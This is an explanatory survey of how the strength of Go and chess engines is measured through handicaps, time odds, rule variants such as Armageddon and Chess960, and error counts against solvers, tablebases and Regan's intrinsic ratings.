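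Handicap games against programs soon tested such guesses. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, and won in 77 moves. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that Fine Art had won 30 of 34 two-stone games against professionals since an update a week earlier. Aja Huang, a strong amateur and member of the AlphaGo team, said he had lost slow games to AlphaGo Master despite receiving four stones.

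The best-documented recent match took place in Seoul in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo in three games. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers chose the two stones and a time advantage to give both sides about the same chance of winning. Shin had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

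Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes Shin's plan for the second game. Two stones are worth a lead of about 17 points, and Shin chose a long, forcing opening that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. The middle of the game was still difficult, and at one stage Shin expected to lose.

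Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. If KataGo's true win rate at two stones were 75%, Shin would still win at least two games out of three about 16% of the time. But the match suggests that two stones is close to the right handicap for the best human in slow games. That is a smaller gap than many people expected, since eight years earlier Fine Art had already beaten professionals who were given two stones.

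Part of the explanation may be that "two stones" does not always mean the same handicap. In an even game, White receives about 7.5 points, called komi, to make up for moving second. When Li Qincheng beat Fine Art with two stones in November 2018, he still had to give White those 7.5 points, according to a contributor to *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018). For Shin's final game, the Hong Kong newspaper report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報, 2026) puts Black's starting lead at 18.5 points and the chance of winning at 99%. If Fine Art's opponents in January 2018 also gave komi, they started with a much smaller lead than Shin did. The time limits may also have differed. Shin had trained for years with programs that the professionals of 2018 had only begun to use.

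An event in April 2026 adjusted the handicap after each game, as an ideal measurement would. The *Code Name* thread lists seven games between anonymous professionals and a program called GreenSpot. Each player had five minutes, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. The professional lost the only three-stone game by running out of time and won the only four-stone game. The professionals then won one of three games with five stones and both games with six. The break-even handicap was therefore around four or five stones, at least twice Shin's. As in chess, humans seem to need a larger handicap when they have less time, but nobody outside the event knows how strong the professionals were. One contributor wondered whether GreenSpot had learned to play complicated but inferior moves, as Leela does at odds.

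### Less time for one engine

Material handicaps suit matches between humans and engines. Matches between two engines more commonly use a handicap in thinking time, which measures efficiency. In October 2021 the chess programmer Ed Schröder published a large set of such tests on rebel13.nl. Schröder wanted to know whether frequent draws meant that engines had almost no room left to improve.

In the main experiment, Stockfish 14 played from balanced openings against a copy of itself with 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as much time. The copy with less time always had 40 seconds for 40 moves, an average of one second a move. Schröder did the same with Komodo Dragon 2.5. The table gives the score of the copy with more time and the corresponding rating lead under Elo's formula.

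| Time per move | Stockfish 14 | Lead | Komodo Dragon 2.5 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds against 1 | 55.4% | 38 | 57.4% | 52 |
| 4 seconds against 1 | 59.9% | 70 | 64.1% | 101 |
| 8 seconds against 1 | 62.5% | 89 | 70.7% | 153 |
| 16 seconds against 1 | 66.8% | 121 | 74.4% | 185 |

These figures can be used to express other improvements as extra time. At this speed, doubling Stockfish's time gains 38 points, so a change to the program that gains two points is equivalent to about 4% more time.

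Further doublings generally helped less. Stockfish gained 38, 35, 15 and 24 points, and Dragon gained 52, 43, 35 and 24. Stockfish's last two figures are probably out of order by chance, because the copy with 16 seconds played only 1,000 games in four matches, and a 250-game match at that draw rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. Weaker engines gained much more. Fruit 2.1, rated about 2700, gained between 112 and 124 points from every doubling.

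Draws explain much of the shrinkage in the gains, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks that the strongest engines are close to their limit. The next table shows how many of the decisive games the copy with two seconds a move won against the copy with one second, calculated from Schröder's scores and draw rates.

| Engine | Approximate rating | Draws | Gain from doubling | Decisive games won by the copy with more time |
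|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 84.1% | 38 | 84% |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 75.8% | 52 | 81% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 65.0% | 88 | 86% |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 45.8% | 120 | 82% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 39.2% | 121 | 78% |

For all of these engines, weak or strong, the copy with twice the time wins about four in five decisive games. The strongest engines gain fewer Elo points from the extra time because they play fewer decisive games. When one copy of Dragon had 16 seconds and the other had eight, 91.9% of the games were draws. Winning every decisive game would have given a lead of 28 points, and the copy with more time led by 24.

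Schröder concluded that there was plenty of room for improvement, because engines rated around 3550 could still lose by a clear margin. The tests show that Stockfish 14 at one second a move was well below perfect play. They probably understate the gap, since a copy with more time shares most of its opponent's weaknesses and can't punish a mistake it would make itself. But they don't show how much room is left at slow speeds, where the gain from each doubling was already falling, or for later versions of Stockfish.

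Doubling the search effort was worth about 105 points in PavelChess's match from unbalanced openings, compared with Schröder's 38. The versions and speeds also differed, so the openings may not be the only cause. Games in Schröder's rating list, the GRL, apparently start from unbalanced gambit positions. Stockfish 14 drew 39% of its games there on one processor core and 61% on 20 cores. Even the 61% rate was lower than in any of Stockfish 14's balanced matches for which Schröder lists a draw rate. Schröder suggested that unbalanced but playable positions might be the future, at least for entertainment.

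Time handicaps can also be used to compare engines with humans. When the Stockfish team released version 11 in January 2020, they estimated that the program, running on a four-core computer, would be about equal to the human world champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time. That is 0.18 seconds a move if the champion takes three minutes. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, and Stockfish 11 gained between 54 and 88 points from each doubling in Schröder's tests, so ten would add roughly 500 to 900 points. This makes the estimate plausible, but the tests covered only one to 16 seconds a move and only games between copies of the same program.

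### How far to trust a handicap result

Leela's programs for odds games are not the strongest programs in ordinary chess. After Nakamura's match, M Ansari, a user in Kaufman's thread, argued that the program looks for the "trickiest" move rather than the strongest, which works well against humans and probably less well against engines. Joshi's results partly support this, since the ordinary search did worse at queen odds once its play became more like a top engine's.

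Kaufman disagreed about other engines. A player who is behind in material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being behind nine units to eight is better than being behind five to four. Kaufman's team also tested the programs against others that had learned from human games, and found the programs far better at odds than any normal engine. Kaufman expected them to have a smaller but still clear advantage against traditional engines.

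The specialised programs are better for measuring how large an advantage a human needs, because tests with an ordinary engine would give too low a figure. But Leela's progress at odds doesn't measure the progress of chess engines. Between Navara's match and Liang's, the break-even rating rose by hundreds of points because the developers had trained a network for a different task.

The result also depends on who the opponent is and how they play. Blass saw no reason to assume that the best player in ordinary chess would be the best at very large odds in very fast games. Xiong said that earlier practice against the queen-odds program had been quite helpful. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, who plays specifically to frustrate computers, is an extreme example. With a Lichess blitz rating of about 2080, he drew five and lost nine of 14 blitz games against Leela at rook odds. In two of the draws, he closed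 the position with pawns and then moved his king back and forth until the game ended by repetition. According to Kaufman's blitz estimates, a player with that rating should score less than 1%, but Restrepo scored 18%.

Restrepo's games show that a break-even rating is not valid far from the break-even point, where players can get draws that the formula doesn't predict. There is more reason to trust the rating near that point. Kaufman found little difference between giving odds to a human rated 2500 and to a human-like program of equal strength in ordinary chess, so the rating doesn't seem to depend much on human nerves or fatigue.

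Graham Laight, another forum contributor, made a more basic point about the opponent in the thread Whittington (2026) and others wrote in *Queen for Knight challenge*. With good play the human would win, so the program cannot win or even draw without a blunder. This is true in the sense that at least one human move must change the game-theoretic value, but the decisive mistake may not look like a blunder. Kaufman said that humans lose partly to tactical errors and partly because Leela gradually outplays them, although at full queen odds there usually has to be a fairly obvious mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. (Winners naturally have high accuracy, so these numbers exaggerate how hard the task was.)

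Giving the human more time is also a handicap. In the thread on Benjamin's match, Jouni Uski suggested that the title should be "Knight + 1 vs 100 time Odds". That ratio is roughly right, since Benjamin had about 90 seconds a move in a game of 60 moves and Leela used between one and one and a half. A knight-odds result therefore depends on the network, search limit and clock, and the estimate of 2600 would probably be higher if Leela also thought for 90 seconds.

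Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected to fast games because humans make careless errors in blitz that prove little about chess. He wanted games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect at slow speeds. He also thought that a strong grandmaster at three minutes plus one second plays about as well as a 2200 player at 30 minutes plus ten seconds. If so, blitz results are still useful if testers subtract several hundred points to convert them to slow games. Whittington's objection applies most to the queen-odds results, since nearly all of them come from blitz or faster games.

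The sizes of the handicaps are uncertain too. Beginners learn that a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Kaufman calls these endgame values that don't apply to the starting position, and proposes different ones based on the odds games, with the removal of White's f-pawn as the unit:

| Missing piece | Textbook value | Kaufman's value as a handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3.0 |
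| Bishop | 3 | 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 4.0 or slightly more |
| Queen | 9 | 8.0 |

Kaufman's blitz estimates fall by 150 points from knight to rook and by 500 from rook to queen. This is about 150 points per unit for the first step and 125 for the second using Kaufman's piece values, compared with 75 and 125 using the textbook values. Kaufman's scale is therefore more even, but this is not independent support for it, since Kaufman used results of this kind to set the values.

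Even with better piece values, handicaps of equal material can differ in difficulty. Two rooks are worth about as much as a queen on Kaufman's scale, but Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks. Kaufman suspects that a network trained for two-rook odds might change this. Against Benjamin, Leela struggled without its queenside knight but broke even without its kingside knight.

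Testers can avoid most of this problem by comparing only results at the same handicap and converting them to break-even ratings, as Kaufman does. Piece values then matter only for choosing which handicap to try. The effect of a time handicap also varies, even though half the time means the same thing for every engine. In Schröder's tests, doubling the time from one second to two raised the rating of the engine ProDeo 3.1 by 127 points and that of Stockfish 14 by 38.

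## Changing the rules so that ties are rare

Forced openings and handicaps keep the rules of chess and change the starting position or the clock. Some organisers and programmers have changed the rules, by counting draws differently, shuffling the pieces before the first move, or altering how the pieces move. The new game may not rank players as ordinary chess does.

### Counting a draw as a win for Black

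Under Armageddon scoring, a draw counts as a win for Black, so every game has a winner. Zermelo's theorem implies that in a game with only two results, one side can force a win. If perfect play in standard chess leads to a draw, Black can force the win under Armageddon scoring, so White needs some compensation, which in human tie-breaks is usually extra time.

*The future of computer chess tournaments*, an article on the championships of the International Computer Games Association, describes what happens when the compensation is too small. In 2022, the equal-hardware and open-hardware championships both ended in ties. The rules called for an Armageddon game if the leaders were still tied after four two-game matches. The participants predicted that whoever drew Black by lot would have an almost decisive advantage, but they could not agree on a better plan, and Black won both deciding games.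 Black would win both games a quarter of the time even if they were fair, so the participants' prediction is better evidence of unfairness than the results.

One proposed remedy was an auction in which White's time advantage grows until one player is willing to take White. According to the article, this works only if somebody eventually bids. With engines, perhaps nobody should, since even twice the opponent's time seldom won a game in Schröder's slower tests. In the forum thread *Is Karmageddon the future of chess?*, a contributor posting as Time suggested basing the terms on each player's view of how to limit Black's castling rights. For 2023, the association adopted shorter games, to fit in more of them, and selected starting positions for playoffs. It kept the Armageddon game as a last resort.

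*I wonder if chess is a draw with less ranks* (Kominek, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with engines playing Chess324, in which the kings and rooks start on their usual squares and each side's other pieces are shuffled separately. Kominek gave White an edge by restricting castling. White could always castle kingside and sometimes queenside, while Black could castle only queenside or not at all. Under Armageddon scoring, White won 5,067,320 of 10,238,400 games, or 49.5%.

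That average includes games between engines of very different strength, where the colours seldom decide the result. Kominek's rating software, which accounts for the engines' strength, estimated White's disadvantage at 11 Elo points, equivalent to a score of 48.4% between equal players. The rules are close to fair on average, but individual positions may not be. If White won 90% of games from half of the positions and 10% from the rest, the average would still be 50%, but two equal engines would each win one game in 82% of their game pairs.

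Nobody knows whether rules that are balanced for engines are also balanced for people. Larry Kaufman thought that a ban on all castling by Black from the usual starting position would give White an evaluation of about 1.2 pawns and 75% of the points, which he considered unacceptable. Kominek replied that such forecasts come from fast games between engines, and that a larger edge for White might be right for grandmasters because they can often get a draw when they need one. Kaufman answered that grandmasters get these draws with memorised defences, which are useless once castling changes, and that engines rated 2800 and 3600 need almost the same edge. Neither had a collection of human Armageddon games to test their claims.

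### Larger leads from the same evidence

In *Armageddon Openings for Computerchess*, Pohl (2019) tested whether this scoring separates engines better. Stockfish played Komodo 13.01 with half as much time as Komodo, first from ordinary openings and then under three sets of Armageddon rules. Pohl counted the draws as Black wins after the games ended. In the next table, each figure for the shorter games combines 2,000 games from four opening sets, and each figure for the longer games covers 500 games. The leads come from Pohl's totals, and the normalized leads count each game separately.

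| Rules | Elo lead, 5-minute games | Normalized lead | Elo lead, 35-minute games | Normalized lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 58 | 87 | 82 | 148 |
| White castles only kingside, Black only queenside | 106 | 107 | 125 | 127 |
| Black cannot castle | 72 | 72 | 101 | 103 |
| Black starts a pawn down | 76 | 76 | 118 | 121 |

Pohl argued that the Elo gap is what matters, because a wider gap needs fewer games to confirm. All three Armageddon rules widened it, but they also made the results noisier, because every game counts as a full win or loss. On the normalized scale, which accounts for this noise, only the first Armageddon rule did better than ordinary chess in the shorter games, and none did in the longer ones. The margins of error are about 16 points for the shorter games and 31 for the longer ones, so the differences between ordinary chess and the best Armageddon rule could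 be due to chance.

Counting by pairs would reduce the noise, as the 2019 forum thread *AlphaZero No Castling Chess* pointed out, but it would help ordinary scoring from the same positions just as much. When only one engine wins with White, it wins the pair 1½–½ under ordinary scoring and 2–0 under Armageddon scoring. All other pairs are tied under both. Armageddon scoring doubles both the lead and the random spread, so the number of games needed stays the same.

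This holds exactly only if Black never wins outright. *AlphaZero No Castling Chess* reports one test in which Black could not castle. White won 177 games, 185 were draws and Black won eight. White's Armageddon score was 47.8%, and the average over all the engines tested was between 50% and 51%. The tester noted that using identical or closely related engines might be a flaw.

Stockfish won all 15 of Pohl's Armageddon matches, as it had won the five ordinary ones. This is weak evidence about whether Armageddon scoring preserves rankings in general, because only two engines played, and neither was playing for the Armageddon result. An engine that knew the rule would take more risks with White and accept any draw with Black. A player's success might then depend more on drawing bad positions and less on winning with Black.

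### Shuffling the pieces

In Chess960, also called Fischer Random Chess, the pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements, the same for both sides. Former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed it to reduce the value of memorised openings. It removes preparation but does little to move the game away from a draw. Michael Banks (2026), in *Chess960 still results in white having an advantage, finds study*, reports that White has an advantage in every starting arrangement. However, Kaufman (2022), in *What is the biggest advantage white has in DFRC?*, thought the advantage never comes close to winning.

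Human games are only slightly more decisive in Chess960 than in classical chess. ChessBase reports that 42 of 100 games were draws in five Chess960 matches in St. Louis, compared with a historical rate of about 50% in classical chess. The margin of error for 100 games is about ten percentage points, and the players and conditions differed from those behind the historical rate.

In Double Fischer Random Chess, each side gets its own arrangement, which gives 921,600 starting positions, some of them very lopsided. TCEC has held finals in both forms and in an event called Fischer Random Double. The next table uses Chessdom's list of results, with the 2021 final added from *TCEC C960 FRC4* (2022), a post on a Chess960 blog. Stockfish played in every final, and each final had 50 games.

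| Final | Event | Stockfish wins | Draws | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Chess960 | 8 | 42 | 0 |
| 2021 | Chess960 | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| January 2022 | Chess960 | 13 | 28 | 9 |
| July 2022 | Chess960 | 17 | 20 | 13 |
| August 2022 | Double Fischer Random | 18 | 23 | 9 |
| May 2023 | Chess960 | 15 | 23 | 12 |
| June 2023 | Double Fischer Random | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| December 2023 | Fischer Random Double | 11 | 29 | 10 |
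| July 2024 | Fischer Random Double | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| February 2025 | Fischer Random Double | 13 | 25 | 12 |
| October 2025 | Fischer Random Double | 18 | 18 | 14 |

Draws fell from 42 in 2020 to 18 in 2025, but the largest single drop, from 47 in the 2021 Chess960 final to 28 in the January 2022 final, came while the format stayed the same. According to *TCEC C960 FRC4*, the organisers had begun using unbalanced opening lines for the last two stages, chosen to be on the edge between a draw and a win for White. Stockfish's opponent also changed from KomodoDragon to Leela, but Leela had drawn 42 games with Stockfish in 2020.

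The organisers also selected positions for the first double-shuffled event. *TCEC DFRC1* (2022), from the same blog, describes a list of 1,600 starting positions from which four engines agreed that White had about a 50% chance of winning. Further analysis with Stockfish shortened the list. The final had 23 draws, more than the Chess960 final a month earlier.

In 2025, the same two engines, Stockfish and Leela, drew 99 of 100 games in a fast match of ordinary chess without an opening book. Ajedrecista (2025), in *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match*, thought that the only loss was on time in a drawn position. In that year's TCEC season final, with forced openings, they drew 43%. They drew 36% in the shuffled final that followed, a difference small enough to be chance. The time controls differed, but most of the fall from 99% seems to come from choosing positions near the border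 between a draw and a win.

Separate arrangements still help because they produce such positions without any forced moves, but they also produce hopeless ones. *TCEC DFRC1* reports an attempt to identify the hopeless ones. Stockfish played a weaker copy of itself, which searched 100,000 positions a move, from 17,739 positions that Stockfish had evaluated at two pawns or more for one side. Presumably the stronger copy defended, and a position remained "busted" if the defence failed.

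| Search by the stronger copy, positions a move | Positions still busted |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 8,071 |
| 1 million | 1,172 |
| 10 million | 83 |
| 100 million | 10 |

Each step retested only the positions that remained after the previous step. A player can therefore hold even a very lopsided position against a much weaker opponent.

Kaufman designed Chess324 to avoid positions that are clearly won (proposal quoted in Picado, 2022, *Chess324*). Each side has 18 possible arrangements, so there are 324 starting positions, or 648 different games when each position is also played with colours reversed. Kaufman compared the most promising positions for White with the Grob, an opening so poor that White is close to losing. None gave White a clearly larger advantage than the Grob gives Black. Kaufman expected the stronger engine to win many of the two-game pairs 1½–½ for years to come.

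The blog post *TCEC C960 FRC4* objected that choosing positions by hand involved too much human judgment, and asked the organisers to publish the positions they had rejected. *Engines Forced to Play Like Us* (2021), by the same blogger, proposed playing two games from each of the 400 positions that can arise after one move by each side, and doing the same in Chess960. This would remove human bias, but many of the 400 positions are close to balanced, so it would probably produce more draws than a hand-picked book.

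### Do shuffled pieces change the ranking?

The ranking of the leading engines hardly changes when the starting position is shuffled. Stockfish won ten of the 11 shuffled finals in the table and every TCEC season final in those years, and Leela was the usual runner-up in both. In the first double-shuffled event, which had 26 engines, Stockfish and Leela tied for first and KomodoDragon came third. These three had also filled the recent season finals.

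Such results might not show smaller changes. Reckless and Stockfish swap places between CCRL's Chess960 and Chess324 lists. This may be noise, or some engines may adapt better to particular starting arrangements.

Shuffling the pieces probably changes the gap between humans and engines. In *Chess960 Superhumans!*, Sadler, a strong player, gives his impression from TCEC's games that the gap is even larger than in normal chess. He didn't measure it, but Kaufman's handicap estimates also favour Leela more when the pieces are shuffled. Humans rely on learned openings more than engines do, so Chess960 measures something closer to calculation and general understanding.

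### Chess with altered rules

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, studied nine small changes to the rules of chess. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who had promoted chess without castling. They trained AlphaZero from scratch for each version, then had it play itself 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute a move. To avoid repeating games, they had it choose each side's first ten moves partly at random.

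| Rule change | Draws, 1 second a move | Draws, 1 minute a move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 97.9% |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Pawns never move two squares | 88.9% | 98.8% |
| Stalemate is a win | 86.1% | 97.1% |
| Pawns may always move two squares ("Torpedo") | 71.9% | 89.4% |
| Pawns may move two squares from their first or second position | 81.0% | 96.4% |
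| Pawns may move backwards | 91.6% | 99.0% |
| Pawns may move sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% |

More thinking time brought more draws in every version, which Tomašev and colleagues take as a sign that all of these games may be draws with perfect play. At the slower speed, chess without castling had only about one percentage point fewer draws than standard chess. Laskos (2019), in *AlphaZero No Castling Chess*, also concluded from games between Leela networks that removing castling lowers the draw rate only a little if both sides play competently. Counting stalemate as a win, a long-debated reform, made little difference either. In *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a 2022 article on the same experiments, Tomašev and colleagues report that it reduced draws by 2.4% at the faster speed and 0.8% at the slower one.

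Only Torpedo chess made a large difference. At the slower speed, it produced five times as many decisive games as ordinary chess. At those draw rates, the largest possible lead between two players rises from about 7 Elo points in ordinary chess to 37 in Torpedo, still far less than TCEC's forced openings allow.

In the first tournament without castling, played by humans in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner, compared with 3.2% of AlphaZero's games at a minute a move. The players were new to the variant and had no established openings to rely on, so the human rate would probably fall as they learned.

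The AlphaZero experiments don't show whether any of these games ranks players as chess does, because AlphaZero played only against itself in each version. Tomašev and colleagues had no outside opponents to measure its strength and assumed that it was similar in every version. They did find that chess knowledge does not always carry over. In 1,000 games from the Chigorin Defence, a known opening for Black, White won 20% under ordinary rules and 72% when pawns could move sideways. AlphaZero also often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns in that version, normally a bad trade. An engine tuned for ordinary chess would be at a disadvantage there against one trained for the new rules, even if it were better at ordinary chess.

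## Scoring moves against known best play

Testers can also measure skill without an opponent by checking each move for mistakes. Even a match of 100 draws contains thousands of moves, and one engine may have made more mistakes that the other failed to exploit.

This method requires a way to determine whether a move has worsened the game-theoretic value of the position. In small games and simple chess endings, a program can calculate the answer exactly. Elsewhere, testers rely on the evaluations of a strong engine.

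### Small games with an exact solver

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested programs that learn by playing against themselves, using AlphaZero's method, to see how far such strong programs are from perfect play. They used two games with exact solvers, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it together with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

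Some programs trained only by self-play, while others also trained on the solver's best moves. Each row of the table covers 60 games that a program played against itself, plus a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Moves matching the solver | Games without a miss | Matches from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | self-play | 78.5% | 0 | 33 of 56 |
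| Connect Four | with solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | self-play | 60.9% | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | with solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | self-play | 47.4% | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | with solver's moves | 100% | 60 | 29 of 35 |

The Connect Four figures overstate the number of real mistakes. The solver picks the fastest win and the slowest loss, so a move that wins more slowly counts as a miss. In Chomp, by contrast, every miss turns a winning position into a losing one.

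The program in the last row played 60 perfect games from the normal start but went wrong in six of 35 random positions, which shows how much the choice of positions matters. Kong and colleagues suggest that the program may be brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches.

Results can also hide mistakes. In the self-play Connect Four games, the player to move won from 117 of the 814 positions that were theoretically lost. Finding a good move does not guarantee a good result either. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested language models on won positions in xiangqi. Google's Gemini chose the reference first move in 45.1% of the positions but won only 22.1% against an active defender. A player who finds the right move 90% of the time would complete a five-move win only 59% of the time, if errors were independent.

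In small games, strong players may make too few mistakes for this kind of score to tell them apart. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) scores language models by their share of optimal moves in small solved games, but the strongest models already play two of these games almost perfectly. Larger games can lack a practical solver to score against. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses a Connect Four solver that needs less than a second for any position, but found no practical solver for Go on a 9 × 9 board and had to use matches against other programs.

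### Chess endings and tablebases

In chess, the exact answers come from tablebases, which give the value of every legal position with a given number of pieces, counting the kings. Many also give the number of moves to mate, or a similar distance. Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced the first free seven-piece set on Lichess.

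Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, used tablebases to test both engines on about 18 million positions with three to five pieces. With neural networks alone and no search, Stockfish gave away 1.47% of the wins and 1.67% of the draws, while Leela gave away 1.32% and 1.07%. Searching 400 positions a move greatly reduced both engines' errors in the four groups of positions where the researchers tried it. The comparison probably understates Stockfish's strength, because the researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, which is below Stockfish's full strength.

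Some of the errors would surprise a human player. In endgames with a queen and rook against a lone pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions where Stockfish's network missed a win, but in only 57.5% of the positions it handled correctly.

*On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022), an earlier paper, tests play with search more broadly. It gave Leela every distinct three- and four-piece position in nine types of ending, except those where no mistake was possible. The table shows the mistakes a strong network made.

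| Ending | Positions | Mistakes, no search | Mistakes, 400 positions a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Three pieces in all | 54,031 | 5 | 0 |
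| Total | 20,687,264 | 47,586 | 714 |

Search cut the error rate from 0.23% to 0.0035%, or about one mistake in 29,000 positions. A network from the start of training made mistakes in 10.0% of positions without search and 0.83% with it. Counting mistakes over 20 million positions easily distinguishes one error in 400 from one in 29,000, a difference that would be hard to detect from game results.

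With search, Leela's remaining mistakes in queen-against-rook endings came only when the win, or the loss that a drawing side had to avoid, was many moves long. Without search, it made more errors at lengths that few positions share. Draws make up only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions, and the network alone lost 2.0% of the draws but spoiled just 0.15% of the wins. This is probably because few such positions appeared in its training data, but Haque and colleagues did not count them.

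Search sometimes made Leela's choice of move worse. In one position, the network alone chose the winning pawn move, but a search of up to 1,600 positions chose a king move that only drew. Leela returned to the pawn move after searching about 2,700 positions. In another position, two king moves won and a third drew. The network rated the third too highly, and search did not correct this until it had examined about 12,000 positions.

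These tests measure soundness and technique in endings, and they count every position equally, whether or not it occurs in a game. They are a poor measure of overall chess strength. In the 50,000-game match described earlier, Stockfish trailed by only about one Elo point when it played without tablebases.

### A stronger engine as judge

For positions with more pieces, testers have to use an engine's evaluations. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has the best-developed method. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), he compares it to a magazine feature in which readers guess the moves of a master game, collect points for each guess and look up their total in a table of skill levels.

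Regan and Haworth used the method to look for rating inflation. They predict how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each move. For example, a position might have three reasonable moves, which the engine evaluates at 0.00, −0.10 and −0.50 pawns for the player to move.

First, the model converts each loss to a scaled loss, δ, because a tenth of a pawn matters less to human players when one side is already far ahead. δ is the difference between the logarithms of (1 + evaluation), ignoring the evaluation's sign. A fall from 0.00 to −0.10 gives δ = ln(1.1) = 0.095, while a fall from +2.00 to +1.90 gives only 0.034. In the example, the three scaled losses are 0, 0.095 and 0.405.

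The model then makes the probability of each move a power of p₀, the probability of the best move:

pᵢ = p₀^(aᵢ), where aᵢ = exp((δᵢ/s)^c).

The parameter s is called sensitivity, and a smaller s means that the player notices smaller differences. The parameter c is called consistency, and a larger c makes big mistakes rarer. For players rated 2700, the fitted values are s = 0.080 and c = 0.513. The exponent for the second move is then

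exp((0.095/0.080)^0.513) ≈ 2.99,

and the exponent for the third is 9.97. Since the three probabilities must add up to one,

p₀ + p₀^2.99 + p₀^9.97 = 1,

which gives p₀ ≈ 0.673. Players rated 1600 have s = 0.168 and c = 0.436, and the same steps give the last column.

| Evaluation | Scaled loss | Chosen by a 2700 player | Chosen by a 1600 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 67% | 59% |
| −0.10 | 0.095 | 31% | 31% |
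| −0.50 | 0.405 | 2% | 10% |

Both players choose the slightly inferior move about equally often. The weaker player chooses the half-pawn mistake five times as often.

To rate somebody, Regan runs the calculation in reverse. He finds the s and c that best fit the player's actual choices, then calculates the average scaled loss that a player with those parameters would have on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, convert this loss into a rating:

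rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average loss.

An average loss of 0.0572, the value for players rated 2700, gives a rating of about 2690. The fixed set makes it possible to compare players who faced different positions.

Regan argues that a professional's 50 games in a year are a small sample but contain about 1,500 move decisions, though the gain in precision is smaller than this suggests. The 1,593 moves analysed from a 2001 tournament in Dortmund give a rating of 2752 with a margin of error of about 115 points, while the results of 50 games, half of them drawn, would give a margin of about 70. The main advantage of rating players by their moves is that the rating does not depend on their opponents' ratings and is still informative when every game is a draw.

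According to Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, FIDE's standard test for cheating relies on Regan's system. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) proposes using each move's loss directly in Elo updates, so that a rating reflects how someone played as well as the result.

### When the judge is weaker than the player

In 2006, the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko ranked 14 world champions by their average loss per move, as measured by Crafty, an engine rated no higher than 2620. José Raúl Capablanca, world champion from 1921 to 1927, came first. Many readers objected that Crafty was weaker than the players it was evaluating. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes how Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with shallower searches and three stronger engines. Capablanca always ranked ahead of Max Euwe, and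 Euwe ahead of Wilhelm Steinitz. The order of players with closer scores was less stable. Crafty placed Anatoly Karpov above Garry Kasparov at every search depth, while Rybka 3 did the opposite.

*Chess Performance Benchmarking* calls it counterintuitive that such a weak judge can rank champions and asks for a justification. One justification is that the judge's errors raise every player's average loss by a similar amount, so large differences between players remain visible. This works only while the players make many mistakes that the judge can detect. Once a player errs less often than the judge, most of their disagreements are the judge's mistakes.

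Regan judged moves with Rybka 3, which at his search depth was no stronger than a leading grandmaster. His formula would give a rating of 3571 to a player who always chose the same moves as Rybka 3, because that player's average loss would be zero. A perfect player would sometimes choose a different move and get a lower rating.

Regan and colleagues took 3571 as a sign that perfect play rates below 3600 when Rybka judges the moves. They also argued that if a player rated 2800 could draw one game in 50 against a perfect opponent, the opponent could be rated at most about 800 points higher. That argument does not need an engine to judge the moves, but nobody knows whether such a player could draw even that often.

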